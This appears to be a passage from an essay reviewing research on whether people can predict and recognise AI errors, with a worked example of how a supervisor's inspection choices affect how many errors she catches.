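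Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on these responses and used it to simulate people's expectations of eight other models. They then scored each model by how well the expectations matched its answers. GPT-4 scored highest (0.57) for a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong. But it scored lowest for a user who needs to be 99% sure, for whom mistakes count 99 times as much as correct answers.

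They conclude that people can become overconfident in the most capable models when mistakes have serious consequences. GPT-4 scored only slightly below the top-scoring model, at 0.379 against 0.392. The low scores of all eight models seem more important. With this weighting, a score is roughly the average chance of failure that people assigned to the questions a model got wrong, so the simulated people would have given each model, on average, a better than 60% chance of success on questions it went on to fail.

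### Do AI errors follow human difficulty?

If an AI fails more often on tasks that people find harder, people's sense of difficulty will help them decide where to look for its errors. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023 on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and text-editing tasks. They rated each item's difficulty using people's estimates of how likely an average person was to fail it. Almost without exception, the models did worse on the items rated as harder.

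However, the models also got easy items wrong. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, and no model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% on even the easiest ones. Apart from GPT-4 on the easier science questions, users could assume that a model would be right in hardly any range of difficulty. In a later document, Zhou and colleagues give anecdotal examples of the same problem in 2024 models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

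Zhou's results may differ from those of Dreyfuss and Raux because the studies covered different ranges of difficulty. Zhou's addition problems ranged from one digit to 100 digits, while Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics problems all came from school tests. Newer studies also disagree. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models and human experts predicted the results of scientific experiments. The models did better on questions that the experts rated as easier and more feasible, but the models' own ratings were a poor guide to how well they did. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), however, found that the exam questions models got wrong corresponded poorly to those that students found hard.

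That study also defines a "brittleness rate" as the share of questions on which the pass rate for models is below 50%, among the third of questions that are easiest for people. Companies could publish a similar figure for systems that people supervise, since supervisors are least likely to look for failures on questions that are easy for people.

### Predicting the failures of current vision models

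The newest image studies mostly test whether machines, rather than people, can predict a model's failures, but they still show how predictable those failures are. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026), a small classifier used only an image and a question to predict whether a much larger model would answer wrongly, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.81. The larger models also shared many types of failure, so a supervisor who learned one model's weaknesses might know something about another's.

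Models are much worse at predicting their own failures. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked models to predict how their accuracy would change as images became harder. All 27 open models underestimated how much their accuracy would fall as the number of objects rose, and 22 of them predicted about the same accuracy with 21 to 50 objects as with one to three. For blur and hidden objects, most predicted too large a drop in accuracy, often to zero.

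The average drop of the other models predicted nearly every model's actual drop better than the model's own forecast did. Commercial models made better forecasts, but these were still no better than that average. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which used a graduate economics exam, found a similar weakness in language models. They could pick out the very hardest tasks, but otherwise their difficulty ratings barely tracked their success. A supervisor deciding what to check should therefore prefer a record of a model's past failures to the model's own difficulty ratings.

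None of these tests asked drivers to predict where a car's software would fail. The closest evidence is the test-track experiment in which half an hour of faultless driving seems to have led people to expect the car to avoid an obstacle.

### Recognizing an error once you have found it

Predicting where an AI will fail helps supervisors only if they can tell that its answer is wrong. In Bansal's game, players could press a button that always gave the correct answer. Real supervisors have no such button, and if they expect the AI to fail where they would struggle themselves, they will check the cases they are least able to judge.

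Zhou and colleagues tested this by asking people to judge the models' answers. Participants often accepted wrong answers as correct, except on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which almost anyone can verify. They could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more of the answers to those questions. It seems that people can expect an error and still fail to recognize it. Most participants were not experts, though, so specialists might do better.

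A human-like wrong answer may also look right. A busy accountant may approve an invoice total if an AI got one digit wrong, but she would notice a total of minus three million. A good test would mix plausible and bizarre wrong answers with correct ones, match them for difficulty, and count how many of each kind people caught. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors. The two closest experiments measured trust and use, not whether people caught the errors.

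In one study, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expectant parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot. Half saw answers that were close to the subject, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. The other half saw equally useless answers that made less sense, such as a discussion of baby food brands. Trust fell 75% further in the second group, and 39% of that group then asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the first group.

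Strange errors might therefore make a supervisor more careful, which would help her catch the next one. They might also lead her to give up on a system that is nearly always right, as this chatbot was.

The other experiment found a much weaker effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI's attempts to draw ten diagrams. The AI failed on one, three or five diagrams, which were either the simplest or the most complex of the ten. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on further diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

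Answering a question about car seats with advice on baby food may seem odder than failing on a simple diagram. Anthis and colleagues also suggest that it matters how clearly people can see an AI's pattern of failures, as well as whether the pattern matches what they expected. People can easily predict what a calculator can do, for example, even though it is nothing like a person.

### Twenty inspections and ten errors

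An invented example shows how finding errors and recognizing them combine. An AI has handled 100 cases and got ten wrong, and its supervisor has time to inspect 20. The number of errors she catches is

catches = 10 × P(inspects, given AI wrong) × P(right, given AI wrong and she inspects)

In world A, the AI tends to fail where she expects. Eight of the ten errors are among the 20 cases she picks, but these cases are hard for her too, and she recognizes only 25% of the errors she inspects. In world B, the errors are scattered, so only two are among her 20 cases, but she recognizes 90% of those she inspects. On average, she catches 2 errors in world A and 1.8 in world B.

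She catches slightly more of the AI's errors in world A (20%) than in world B (18%). In world A she inspects 80% of the errors instead of 20%, because she can predict them, but she recognizes only 25% of those she inspects instead of 90%, because she shares the AI's difficulties. If she recognized only 20% in world A, she would catch 16% of the errors, fewer than in world B.

The number of cases she can inspect matters more. The table assumes that the eight expected errors are spread evenly over her first 20 choices and the other two over the remaining 80 cases.

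| Cases inspected | Errors caught in world A | Errors caught in world B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 9.0 |

World B overtakes world A at 23 cases. In general, if a supervisor can inspect a share f of the cases, choosing perfectly makes her at most 1/f times as likely to inspect an error as choosing at random. That limit is a factor of two if she inspects half the cases, five if she inspects 20% and 100 if she inspects 1%. Knowing where to look might therefore help greatly when someone can check only a small share of a large volume of work, but it doesn't help a rater who reads every output.

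The count leaves out correct answers that she overrules. She would probably overrule more of them in world A, where she works on the cases she finds hardest.

She would do worse than with scattered errors if all ten errors were on easy-looking cases and she inspected the 20 hardest-looking ones. She would then catch none, however good she was at recognizing mistakes. If she picked 20 cases at random, she would again catch 1.8 errors on average. A supervisor who suspects that an AI fails in unexpected places should therefore choose at least some of the cases she checks at random.

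She could do much better than in either world if she had learned a pattern in the AI's errors and didn't make the same errors herself. If eight of her 20 cases were errors and she had a 90% chance of recognizing each, she would catch 7.2 on average. A program might be able to pick the cases for her, so that she wouldn't need to learn the pattern. If its warning scores followed two bell curves of equal width, one for errors and one for correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.80 (about what the vision study reported), the 20 highest-scoring cases would contain between five and six of the ten errors on average. She would catch about five if she still recognized 90% of them.

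In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident made up 15% of the total but contained about 47% of its errors. People working alone were right on about 62% of those errors, so having people check only these sentences would catch somewhat more than a quarter of all the AI's errors.

### Three meanings of "human-like"

People who want AI errors to be more human-like may want the AI to fail on the same cases as people, give the same wrong answers, or fail where people expect. The invented examples below show that these properties don't have to go together.

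| What happens | Does the supervisor fail too? | Same wrong answer? | Does she expect the AI to fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In low sun, both she and the car read a red light as green | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In thick fog, she takes a shape for a bush and the car takes it for a bin | Yes | No | Yes |
| In good light, both take a flooded lane for a wet road | Yes | Yes | No |
| She recognizes a flooded lane, and knows that her car misjudges them | No | Does not arise | Yes |
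| The car misses a trailer in plain view | No | Does not arise | No |

She and the car can give the same wrong answer only if both fail. Otherwise, any combination is possible. Her expectations influence whether she looks. Shared failures limit what she can correct, and when she and the car also give the same wrong answer, she has no disagreement to notice.

A high error consistency (κ) therefore doesn't show that people can predict a model's errors. The supervisor in the third row shares the car's error but doesn't know that either is wrong. Training a vision model on human judgements could increase all three properties at once.

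It may be better to make an AI's errors easier to predict without making them more like people's. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. A driver who was told that her car often misjudges flooded lanes on fast roads would know when to pay attention, and she could still judge the water as well as before. The company would have to rewrite the description after any update that changed which situations the car misjudges.
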